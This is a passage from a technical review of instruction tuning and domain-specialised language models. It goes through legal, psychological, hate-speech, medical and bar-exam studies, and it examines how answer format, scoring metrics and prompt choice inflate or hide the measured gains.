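|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20.8 | 11.1 | 32.8 | 31.5 |
| Base | 31.4 | 20.9 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| XL | 48.3 | 46.2 | 57.0 | 59.1 |
| XXL | 33.5 | 53.1 | 60.4 | 60.0 |

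For XL, general data alone produced nearly nine points of the eleven-point gain. (The paper's text gives 56 for that run, but its category scores average 57.0.) Adding legal data raised the score by about four points for Base and two for XL and slightly lowered it for the other two sizes, for an average gain of about one point.

The large gain from general data is odd, since Flan-T5 had already been trained on data of this kind. One possible explanation, which the experiments do not test, is that the untuned models were losing marks in this set-up for superficial reasons, such as the form of their answers, and that almost any further instruction tuning would have fixed this.

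Training on legal data alone made the three smaller models worse and almost halved the smallest model's score. The XXL model improved, but from the same unreliable starting point. Niklaus and colleagues think the problem may be that LawInstruct words its instructions differently from the data that Flan-T5 was first trained on. Results on contract tasks are consistent with this. After tuning, XL scored about 10 points lower on the LegalBench tasks built on CUAD, a collection of contracts annotated by legal experts. LawInstruct also has tasks built on CUAD, but they are worded very differently. XL improved on two other sets of contract tasks, where the wording in training and test was similar. If this explanation is right, training on the same subject matter did not prevent scores from falling when the wording changed.

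Several other ways of adding legal material or variety did little:

- Ten paraphrases of each instruction worked no better overall than a single version.
- In a multilingual model, training on all 24 languages gave no significant advantage on the English benchmark over training on English alone.
- Continued pretraining on a large legal corpus before tuning raised the Small model's score from 34.9 to 39.3, but did not help the other sizes.

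Earlier general tuning mattered a great deal. With the same final training data, XL reached 59.1 when it started from Flan-T5 but only 40.3 when it started from T5, which had no FLAN-style training. *LawInstruct* is therefore good evidence for the original FLAN idea that broad training helps with new tasks, but weak evidence that legal training adds much to it. It also shows that small models can improve on held-out tasks, since general data raised the Small model's score by 12 points. That model had already been instruction-tuned once, unlike the small models that got worse in the FLAN experiments.

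### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

The most ambitious claim for transfer within one field comes from psychology. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, converted the records of 160 psychological experiments to plain text. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. Each record gives the experiment's instructions, then what one participant saw and chose in each trial. The team tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101 to produce Centaur, using a memory-saving form of LoRA and computing the loss only on the participants' choices. The added weights amount to 0.15% of the original model's.

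Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with untuned Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. They scored each model by its average loss per choice, so lower is better. A loss of 0.44 means the model typically gave about 64% probability to what the person did, and a loss of 0.58 means about 56%.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Psychologists' models |
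|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in experiments from the training set | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The last three rows show tests of transfer, each with a bigger change from the training data. In the first, participants made the same kind of decisions as in a training experiment, but in a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships. The second was a three-option bandit, a gambling task in which people learn by trial and error which option pays best. Psych-101 has bandits with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The psychologists' model did very badly here, partly because its settings came from the two-option version. The third test was on logical reasoning, and Binz and colleagues had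 kept all studies of it out of the training data, much as Wei and colleagues held out whole clusters.

Tuning lowered the loss in every row, which is transfer by the definition used here, but the logical reasoning result is harder to interpret. The questions were based on the US law school admission test, which has five options per question, and guessing evenly among them gives a loss of 1.61. If the experiment kept that format and recorded only those answers, Centaur improved on Llama but did no better than even guessing. A model can also lower this kind of loss by learning how erratic people's choices are in general, without learning anything about the task.

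Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six more kinds of experiment from outside its training data, including moral decisions and economic games, and it predicted people's behaviour well in all of them. Untuned and smaller models did so less consistently. One smaller model, Minitaur, which the team built in the same way from the 8-billion-weight Llama, did well on experiments close to its training data but generalised less reliably to others. This shortfall is milder than the outright losses in the FLAN experiments, but it suggests that model size still affects how well the skill carries over.

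### Whether Centaur uses its instructions

If many-task training teaches a model to follow instructions, its predictions should suffer badly when the instructions are missing or wrong. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They changed the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but left the record of what the participant saw and did.
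- They deleted everything except the sequence of choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever came before or after.

When the instructions were missing or misleading, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks and untuned Llama on two. When given only the sequence of choices, it beat the psychologists' models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical patterns, such as a participant's tendency to repeat the last choice or to alternate. They also report that Centaur did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so the missing material mattered. They think such models need testing on unusual inputs, but that the result doesn't invalidate the general approach.

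Some parts of this test are easier to explain away than others. The record of trials often reveals the task. In one experiment, it describes a tree, whether the participant chose to plant it and the points that followed, so a reader could work out most of the rules. The order to answer J is also a poor test of a model meant to predict people. The record shows that the participant pressed other keys too, so a sensible forecaster would ignore the order. The choices-only result is harder to dismiss because that text contains no task, but it may partly reflect how poorly the psychologists' models capture habits such as repetition.

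All four tasks also came from the training set, where Centaur could have learned the typical pattern of choices in each experiment. Liu and Ding did not repeat the test on the new cover story, the three-option task or logical reasoning, so the evidence for transfer still stands. But their test undermines the explanation that Centaur transfers because it has learned to read instructions. Habits of repeating or alternating choices are common to many experiments and could carry over even if Centaur ignored the instructions.

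Xie and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, after they removed the crucial information from the instructions and Centaur still did much better than the psychologists' models. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Jeffery Bowers, a psychologist, and colleagues found in their own tests that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. Other critics are more concerned with what Centaur explains than with how well it predicts. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the Psych-101 data but disputes the model's value for a theory of the mind, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the step from matching people's behaviour to sharing their mental mechanisms. Binz and colleagues do not appear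 to have published a reply to any of these criticisms.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Hate-speech classification resembles legal labelling in that the right answer depends on definitions that differ between teams of annotators. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) combined 36 English datasets, with about 650,000 examples in total, and tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on all of them. They tested the resulting model, HIPPO, on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. They then trained nine more models, each without one of those nine datasets, and tested each on the dataset left out of its training. Most of the scores are macro-F1.

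| Test | Untuned | Tuned without this dataset | Tuned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| OffensEval C (type of target) | 43.0 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| EDOS B (type of sexism) | 37.9 | 43.4 | 71.2 |
| HatEval B (includes whether a post is aimed at an individual) | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |
| HASOC C (whether a post has a target) | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 |

Training on the other datasets raised the average by 6 points, and adding the target dataset raised it by another 14, so transfer accounted for about 30% of the full gain. This is an easier test than FLAN's because the remaining datasets usually include one with much the same task on different posts. On the four tasks without such a counterpart, the average rose from 41.3 to 46.9 with the target dataset left out of training and to 67.1 with it included, so transfer accounted for only about a fifth of the gain.

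The averages also obscure losses on six of the 17 tasks, where the model tuned without the task's dataset scored below the untuned model. Three of the six involve deciding whether a post has a target, or what kind, and Edman and colleagues suspect that the datasets label this differently. In HatEval's training data, 51% of posts count as targeted, compared with 85% in HASOC and 88% in OffensEval. A model that learns from one of these datasets how common the label is, or how broadly to apply it, will misapply the label on another. On HASOC C, even the model that trained on the dataset scored 10 points below the untuned one.

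Mixing datasets helped more when the mix included the target dataset. HIPPO beat models trained only on the target dataset on 14 of 17 tasks, by 2.3 points on average. Training on all 260 tasks helped Lawma in a similar way. Model size mattered here too. A version with 32 billion weights averaged 71.7, slightly more than HIPPO. One with 0.6 billion averaged only 29.4, even though its training included the target datasets, often because it failed to give a valid answer.

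The six-point gain from transfer may be partly due to the prompts. Edman and colleagues gave the untuned model the same short instructions used in training, without the datasets' definitions or annotation guidelines, and they acknowledge that better prompts would probably have raised its scores. The fully trained model also generally scored lower than the untuned model when classifying posts in other languages. Less tuning may be better for a model that has to work beyond its training language, since a version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset avoided most of this loss and did better than the untuned model on a set of short tests for particular kinds of hate speech.

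### When one task helps another but not the reverse

Wei and colleagues' finding that performance rose with the number of task clusters encouraged developers to add every task they could find. Siboni and Rostami (2026) argue in *A Helps B While B Hurts A* that this was a mistake. They had a language model write eight types of exercise from 110 papers on motor control, including definitions, multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and critiques of a study's methods. They then tuned models on different mixtures of these types and tested each model on the types left out of its training. Every mixture had 6,000 examples, divided equally among its types, so adding a type meant fewer examples of each of the others. Because all the exercises came from the same papers, differences in subject matter could explain little of the result.

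Transfer between two exercise types often differed by direction. On the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion weights, putting definitions in the mixture in place of an average exercise type raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 percentage points, while adding multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Only three of the 28 pairs of exercise types showed such a clear reversal on this model, and four did on a Mistral model. But in about half of the pairs on each model, the effects in the two directions reliably differed. A developer who picks training tasks for their similarity to the target will miss this difference, because similarity is the same in both directions.

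Siboni and Rostami describe accuracy on a target task with a simple equation:

accuracy = μ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₇z₇

Here μ is a constant, z is 1 if an exercise type is in the mixture and 0 if it isn't, and β is the effect of including it. The number of types in a mixture is the sum of the z's. If the equation also had a term for the number of types, one could add a constant to every β, subtract the same constant from the coefficient on that term, and get the same predictions. The data can therefore show that the average added type helps, but not that having more types helps in itself. Suppose one type adds six points and another takes away two. Training on both is four points better than training on neither, so more types seem to help, but the best mixture includes only the first.

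For the largest Qwen3 model, the choice of types explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on new mixtures, and a linear effect of the number of types explained 11%. The critiques interfered most, lowering accuracy on multi-hop questions by almost 10 points relative to an average type. Training on all seven other types raised multi-hop accuracy from 20% to only 22%, while a mixture that left out the critiques and two other types reached 34%. Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions for this and seven similar comparisons before running them. The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 points for assuming that the choice of mixture makes no difference.

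The pattern was much the same in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and critiques lowered scores on multi-hop questions by at least nine points at every size. Limited capacity, the explanation Wei and colleagues suggested for their small models, is therefore unlikely to be the main cause here. The pattern changed more when Siboni and Rostami switched to abstracts on cancer immunotherapy, but that comparison is less reliable because the collection gave them far fewer training and test examples.

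Some of the measured transfer may reflect answer style. A program marked open-ended answers correct if they were close enough in meaning to reference answers written by a language model, and no person checked the results. When Siboni and Rostami looked only at one-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained, but two others disappeared or reversed. Legal labelling tasks, where the answer is a single letter, would avoid this problem, but the study did not include any.

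The method takes little enough computing for a specialised project to copy. Twenty-four short training runs were enough to choose a good mixture, and for the largest model they took the equivalent of about 22 hours on one graphics processor. On the other exercise types, the chosen mixtures scored an average of 2.4 points lower than training on everything, so a developer needs to know which task matters most. The method needs no training examples from that task, but it needs a labelled test set to score the runs. A law firm with a one-off question and no labels could use a many-task model, but it could not tell whether the training had helped or hurt.

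## The case that tuning changes the answer's form more than its accuracy

After tuning on a few thousand court cases, a language model writes more like a lawyer, using the right vocabulary, keeping to the requested format and giving a definite verdict. Sceptics argue that these changes account for most of the measured gains. In their view, a few thousand labelled cases contain too little text to add much knowledge, and mainly show the model which kind of response, among those it could already write, the user wants.

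The idea comes from research on chatbots. Chunting Zhou and colleagues tuned a Llama model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. In 43% of comparisons, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's. *LIMA*, their 2023 paper, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model gets its knowledge and abilities almost entirely from pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people.

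*LIMA* measured whether people liked a chatbot's answers, so it is not direct evidence about expert predictions. But if the hypothesis holds for them too, tuning should improve the wording of a model's explanations more than its predictions. Gains should also shrink when scoring gives no credit for format.

### Verdicts and explanations in Indian appeals

Nigam, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Judgment Reimagined*, scored verdicts and explanations separately. Their dataset, PredEx, contains 15,222 judgments from India's Supreme Court and High Courts. Ten annotators, most of them law students, marked the passages that carry the judge's reasoning. A model reads the case and predicts whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal, sometimes with an explanation. Of the 3,044 test appeals, half succeeded, so guessing gets 50% right. (The texts come from finished judgments, so leakage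 is possible.)

The team instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B, a general model with 7 billion weights, on the other 12,178 cases. It also trained conventional classifiers on the same cases, and RoBERTa did best among those classifiers.

| Accuracy on PredEx | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained as a classifier | 78.2% | – |
| Gemini Pro, untuned | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, untuned | 57.3% | 50.3% |
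| Llama-2-7B, tuned on verdicts | 51.8% | – |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned on verdicts and explanations | 51.9% | 52.2% |

In tests by Nigam and colleagues, instruction tuning cut Llama's accuracy from 57.3% to 51.8%, which is close to guessing, when the model had to give only a verdict. Yet they write in their abstract that tuning "has markedly improved the predictive accuracy and explanatory depth" of the models. The accuracy comparison was slightly uneven because the untuned model had two solved cases in its prompt and the tuned model had only an instruction, but training on 12,178 cases should have helped more than those two examples.

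When Llama also had to explain its verdicts, tuning raised its accuracy by two points and its macro-F1 from 0.38 to 0.50. Always giving the same verdict on a balanced test set produces a macro-F1 of 0.33, so 0.38 implies that the untuned model gave the same verdict in roughly 19 out of 20 cases. Tuning made the model give the other verdict more often but barely improved its accuracy.

Nigam and colleagues dropped the cases in which a model produced no result, so these figures also leave out one possible benefit of tuning, which is that a model may learn to answer every time.

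The second test used 54 cases that legal experts had annotated, taken from an older collection, ILDC. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 57.4%, or from 23 correct verdicts to 31. This is the best result for tuning in the study, but the sample is tiny, and tossing a coin for each case would get 31 or more right about one time in six.

The explanations changed more than the verdicts. ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a text shares with a reference text, rose from 0.32 to 0.50 on PredEx. A senior legal expert, who is also one of the paper's authors, rated explanations for 50 PredEx cases and the 54 ILDC cases on a scale from 1 to 5. On PredEx, the average rating fell from 3.06 to 2.84. For ILDC, the published averages are 3.65 before tuning and 3.30 after it, but the paper also reports how many explanations got each rating, and those counts give the opposite result:

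- untuned: (0 × 1 + 9 × 2 + 22 × 3 + 21 × 4 + 2 × 5) / 54 = 3.30
- tuned: (2 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 16 × 3 + 24 × 4 + 9 × 5) / 54 = 3.65

The published table therefore appears to have the two rows swapped. The same calculation reproduces both PredEx averages, so the ratings did fall on one set and rise on the other. With so few ratings, the fall could easily be due to chance, and the rise is only slightly more convincing. Nigam and colleagues also write that the tuned model surpassed legal professionals by reaching a rating of 4. On their scale, a 4 means the explanation is comparable to the reference, and only a 5 can mean it is better. On PredEx, the tuned model got one 5 and the untuned model got three.

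In one of the paper's examples, a bank held a company's sugar as security for a loan, and a High Court ordered that part of the money from its sale go to cane growers and workers. The bank appealed and won. Untuned Llama's explanation was that the bank's rights came first and the High Court's decision would be reversed, yet its verdict was "rejected". The tuned model gave the verdict "accepted" and copied two paragraphs of the judgment almost word for word. The untuned model's explanation favoured the correct side but its label was wrong, which is the kind of mistake that sceptics say tuning fixes.

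### Why shared words are a poor measure of prediction

In the sugar case, the copied paragraphs were also the ones annotators had marked as the reference explanation, so copying gives a very high ROUGE score whether or not the model has understood anything.

The problem is worse when the verdict itself is part of the text being scored. ROUGE-1 is usually twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Suppose a court's ruling is "The court orders the defendant to pay the plaintiff 120,000 riyals", and two models predict it:

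| Predicted ruling | Right outcome? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The court orders the plaintiff to pay the defendant 120,000 riyals | No | 1.00 |
| The claim succeeds in full | Yes | 0.13 |

The first prediction has the wrong party paying but gets a perfect score because it uses the same words. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, still scores it 0.80 and scores the correct prediction zero. Measures that compare meanings instead of exact words, such as BERTScore, penalise paraphrase less, but they don't measure whether the predicted winner is right either.

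This makes it hard to interpret the results of Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?* They tuned two Llama models on 3,752 judgments from Saudi commercial courts and tested them on 538 more. Each model read the facts and the court's reasons, which can reveal the outcome, and wrote the ruling. ROUGE-1 rose from 0.08 to 0.50 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.12 to 0.53 for the 8-billion-parameter one. They did not report how many of the generated rulings favoured the right party or awarded the right sum.

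Much of the improvement from tuning was probably in style. When Kmainasi and colleagues put one similar solved case in the smaller model's prompt, ROUGE-1 rose to 0.29. That increase was half the gain that tuning produced, and it required no change to the weights.

Kmainasi and colleagues also had an untuned Llama model grade the rulings from 1 to 10. For the larger model, tuning raised the average grade for clarity from 5.8 to 8.2 and for consistency from 5.9 to 8.7, but the grade for faithfulness to the facts and principles of the real ruling rose only from 6.0 to 6.4. Faithfulness improved least for the smaller model too. They describe eight grading criteria, including accuracy, but report results for only six, and accuracy is not one of them.

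Instruction tuning has a similar bias towards wording, because the training loss sums a term for every token of the answer. Suppose the answer is a one-token verdict followed by a 300-token explanation. Raising the probability of the correct verdict from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the total loss by about 0.6, while lowering the loss on each explanation token by just 0.01 lowers the total by 3. Training therefore adjusts the weights mostly to improve the explanation. This might help explain the weak verdicts on PredEx, but it can't fully account for them, since the version of Llama tuned on verdicts alone did no better.

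### Bar exam questions from Bangladesh

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of shared words, but the scoring can still depend on format. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tuned three small Qwen3.5 models on 2,165 questions and answers about Bangladeshi statutes, in Bangla and English. The training prompts included the legal text needed for the answer. They tested the models on 200 questions from the 2022 and 2023 bar exams, in both languages. In some runs, a search program added statute sections to the prompt.

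The clearest change was in the language of the answers. Before tuning, the models answered 44.0% to 53.2% of the Bangla questions mostly in English. After tuning, they did so for less than 1%.

Accuracy rose after tuning by 7.3 percentage points for the 0.8-billion-weight model and 6.3 for the 2-billion-weight model. The 4-billion-weight model had no net gain because it did better in Bangla but worse in English. Better formatting probably explains part of the improvement. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it could not find an option letter, and tuning cut the share of such answers from about 14% to 0.5% for the smallest model and from 21% to 0.5% for the 2-billion-weight model. Even if the newly readable answers were random guesses among four options, they would add about three points to the smallest model's accuracy and five to the 2-billion-weight model's.

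Mahadi and colleagues also found that the two smaller models benefited much more from the added statute sections after tuning. They initially took this to mean that the models were using the law better, but noted that choosing the correct option does not prove that a model relied on the statute.

A month later, Mahadi and colleagues tested this directly in a follow-up with the same main title. They tuned each of six models three times and compared three ways of scoring the same 398 answers. The strictest accepted only a line in exactly the format used in training. A more lenient one searched the whole answer for an option letter. The third checked which of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, without using a written answer.

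| Gain from tuning, in percentage points | Exact format | Lenient | Most probable letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | +50.0 | +20.9 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +39.7 | +10.3 | +1.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | +10.1 | +10.1 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | +9.8 | +6.5 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +9.3 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0.0 |

After tuning, Qwen3.5 2B scored 54% under all three scoring methods. Before tuning, it scored 4%, 33% or 51% depending on the method, because only 5.8% of its answers used the required format. A researcher who used only exact-format scoring would conclude that tuning had taught the model a great deal of Bangladeshi law. Gemma 4 E2B appeared to improve by ten points, although it had become slightly worse at choosing the right option.

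Small models often favour a particular option letter, so Mahadi and colleagues also asked each question four times with the options in different positions, and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. With retrieved statute sections in the prompt, tuning raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on this test from 2.0% to 13.1% in Bangla and from 15.6% to 34.8% in English. Its gain was only 1.8 points when the options were in a single order. Tuning seems to have improved the consistency of the model's choices more than their accuracy.

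To find out whether tuning made the models rely more on the statute, the team wrote 150 new questions. Two legally trained reviewers later confirmed every answer. In one condition the prompt contained no law, and in another it contained the section that settles the question along with four other sections of the same act. The effect of tuning on the use of the law is

(tuned with law − tuned without law) − (untuned with law − untuned without law)

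For Qwen3.5 2B, the law raised the score by 19.4 points before tuning (from 57.3% to 76.7%) and by 18.4 points after it (from 60.0% to 78.4%), so the gain was 1.0 point smaller after tuning. Across the six models, the change in this gain ranged from −1.8 to +5.1 points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The models did use the law, since replacing the decisive section with an irrelevant one lowered scores in five of the six models, by 8.0 to 15.3 points before tuning and by about 14 or 15 points afterwards. The drop grew from 8.0 to 14.0 points for the smallest Qwen model, which may hint at greater reliance on the law, but it shrank slightly for the two strongest models. The test's 150 questions are too few to reliably detect an effect of a few points. Training also supplied only one section at a time, and models trained on several at once might learn to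 pick out the relevant one.

On the follow-up's 150 questions without any law in the prompt, tuning raised the scores of the two weakest models by 13 and 16 points and lowered those of the two strongest by 8 and 11. These results don't support the sceptics' most extreme view, that tuning has no effect on accuracy. Some of the improvement may again come from steadier choices, but the losses show that tuning can make a model that already does well perform worse.

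### Base models and clinical calculations

Sceptics can also point to *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), which examines general instruction tuning in medicine and mathematics. It compares eight open-weight base models, which have had only pretraining, with the instruction-tuned version of each. One of its tests, MedCalc, has about 1,000 clinical calculations, such as working out a dose or a risk score from a patient description. Each model attempted every question 20 times without being shown solved examples, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

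| Questions solved in 20 attempts | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 42.7% | 30.4% |
| SmolLM 3B | 61.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3 3B | 62.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 63.0% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.2% | 70.1% |

The base model won in six of the eight pairs, but the test favoured base models. Munjal and colleagues started each of a base model's 20 attempts with a different first token, which produces varied answers. They drew each tuned model's 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If a model's attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of 20 is right is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt would then solve 88% of the questions, while one that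 repeats itself would stay near 10%. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried the same sampling method on both groups.

The pattern of results fits this explanation. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model, solved 93% of the diagnosis questions. Many clinical scores of this kind are small whole numbers, which are easy to get right with 20 different guesses. The data may also contain a mistake, because the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B come from different developers, yet their scores match to two decimal places in six of the seven categories.

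The study is therefore poor evidence that instruction tuning makes models worse at clinical calculations. It fits better with the more modest claim that base models can often produce the right answer among their likely responses. If so, tuning may help mainly by making that answer the most likely one. That would still improve accuracy for a doctor who reads only one answer.

### Results with more legal text

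PredEx was a hard test for tuning in some respects. Llama-2-7B was a small model even in 2024, and Nigam and colleagues showed it only the last 1,000 words of each judgment to stay within its input limit. They suspect the model missed important context.

These excuses are only partly convincing. RoBERTa has about a twentieth as many weights as Llama, yet it scored 78.2% after training on the same cases. It did read the whole of each judgment, in overlapping chunks, but an earlier study that Nigam and colleagues cite got its best results from the last 512 tokens alone. RoBERTa's score also weakens the sceptics' case, because it shows that training on 12,178 labelled cases can raise accuracy on this task far above chance. The failure on PredEx may therefore reflect how the team tuned Llama more than any general limit on what tuning can teach.

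The same group's next model supports this reading. *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024) introduces a collection of 702,945 Indian cases from all levels of the courts. The team continued Llama-2-7B's pretraining on about 138,000 of these judgments and then instruction-tuned it with LoRA on the PredEx training cases. The table shows accuracy on the PredEx test set.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
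|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 50.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Continued pretraining, then instruction tuning (INLegalLlama) | 52.0% | 76.1% |

With continued pretraining but no instruction tuning, the model scored 50.9% when it also had to explain its verdict, so neither step achieved much alone. Together they added about 25 points. On the 54 ILDC cases, INLegalLlama got 72.2% right. Sceptics could reply that they would expect this, because pretraining supplies the legal knowledge and tuning teaches the model to use it. Even if so, tuning can make a large difference to accuracy when the model has that knowledge.

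The model that had only continued pretraining often gave no usable answer. In one example, it kept repeating "The order is upheld" without a clear decision. Its reported accuracy on ILDC is 58.8%, which is impossible if all 54 cases were counted, since 31 correct answers make 57.4% and 32 make 59.3%. The team probably left out cases where the model gave no verdict. If so, the published accuracies again don't measure how much tuning helped the model to answer.

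It is still unclear why INLegalLlama did so well with explanations and so badly without them. *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* suggests that explaining a decision helps the model reach it. But the prompts ask for the verdict first, and the published examples follow that order, so the model gave its verdict before it wrote any reasons. Training on the explanations may have helped in some other way. Some PredEx test cases may also have been in the pretraining text, since both datasets came from the same website, but remembered verdicts should also have helped when the model gave only a verdict.

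This comparison also tests text-overlap scores directly. INLegalLlama was 24 points more accurate than the PredEx version of the tuned model, but its ROUGE-1 was only 0.51, up from 0.50, and its BERTScore was slightly lower. Anyone relying on those scores would have missed the improvement. The expert noticed some of it, raising the average rating on PredEx from 2.84 to 3.54.

The most impressive figure in the abstract, an F1 score of about 90%, comes from small conventional classifiers, not INLegalLlama. One of them, InLegalBERT, correctly predicted 89% of High Court decisions from 2020 to 2024 after training on cases from all levels of the courts, compared with 63% after training only on the older and smaller ILDC collection. Training on more labelled cases, from more courts, evidently improved its ability to predict outcomes, since a classifier produces no text whose wording could improve.

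Lawma's lead over commercial models is also hard to attribute to format, since strong models seldom have trouble answering a multiple-choice question in the required form. Lawma probably learned the coders' conventions from its training labels, and these conventions determine whether a label is right, although a sceptic could argue that they are much like a format.

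## The case that general models make specialised tuning unnecessary

A tuned model is tied to the general model it started from, which soon becomes outdated. A hospital that tuned a 2024 model on its own records has to repeat the work to benefit from a better 2026 model, while one that relies on prompts can switch in an afternoon. Supporters of general models add that pretraining already covers most public expertise, since statutes, court opinions and medical journals are online. Users can add whatever is missing, such as definitions or rules for doubtful cases, to the prompt. On this view, each new generation of general models should overtake the specialised models built from the last one.

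### Finance and medicine in 2023

In March 2023, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. When Xianzhi Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on financial tasks later that year, it easily beat BloombergGPT on questions that require calculations from company reports. FinMA, a group of Llama models that Qianqian Xie and colleagues had instruction-tuned on financial tasks, was better than GPT-4 at labelling the sentiment of financial news but much worse at the calculations.

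The best-known result for general models came from medicine in November 2023. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft developed Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. For each test question, a program finds the five most similar questions in a training set and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for each. GPT-4 then answers five times with the options in different orders, and the most frequent answer is used. Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. The 2025 survey *Advances in Large Language Models for Medicine* treats Medprompt as a sign that good prompts may be a cheaper alternative to tuning.

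Medprompt did need labelled data, because it drew its examples from MedQA's training set of about 10,000 questions with answers. A year later, Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, needed only a plain prompt to beat GPT-4 with Medprompt, and that adding solved examples made o1-preview's results worse. Supporters of general models would predict this. But GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 came from different companies, so we can't tell from comparing them whether Google's medical tuning helped.

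### Medical models against their parents

The fair way to measure what specialisation adds is to compare a specialised model with its parent, the general model it was built from. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, did this for ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They later extended the study to questions about clinical notes and to tuning on each task.

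The researchers chose the prompt separately for every model. When the prompt included solved examples, they tried 11 formats with 10 sets of three examples and kept whichever of the 110 combinations did best on validation questions. They then compared each medical model with its parent on the test questions, and resampled the test set 10,000 times to see how much the difference depended on the choice of questions. A medical model won only if the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero. An interval that included zero counted as a tie.

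| Test | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after tuning on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after tuning on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

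Each percentage is out of all pairings of a medical model with a dataset. In every test where Jeong and colleagues only prompted the models, the medical versions lost more often than they won.

Answer format caused some of the losses. When the team had each model pick the most probable option letter instead of writing an answer, losses on medical knowledge without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and wins rose to 16.9%. Format may also explain some of the wins. Clinical-Camel, built from a Llama 2 model that had not been instruction-tuned, won on 87.5% of the clinical-note datasets without examples, but on none with three examples, which showed the parent model what an answer should look like.

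The last two rows of the table are less favourable to general models than the study's title suggests. They show results after the team used LoRA to tune every model, medical and general, on each dataset's own training questions. The medical models then led slightly on medical knowledge, by an average of 1.6 points, and almost always tied with the general models on clinical notes. Both kinds of model had been unreliable on the notes with prompts alone, and both did well after tuning. The study is therefore evidence against adapting a model to medicine as a whole, but not against training it on the target task. Most of the medical adaptation was continued pretraining on published medical articles, which the parent models had probably seen already.

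### How a shared prompt creates a false gain

Many papers use the same prompt for both models, which sounds fair. But if the researchers chose that prompt because it suits the specialised model, the comparison favours that model. Write M(p) for the medical model's accuracy with prompt p, G(p) for its parent's, and p* for the prompt that suits the medical model best. The two ways of measuring the gain are

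shared prompt: M(p*) − G(p*)

separate prompts: M(p*) − (the highest value of G(p) over all prompts)

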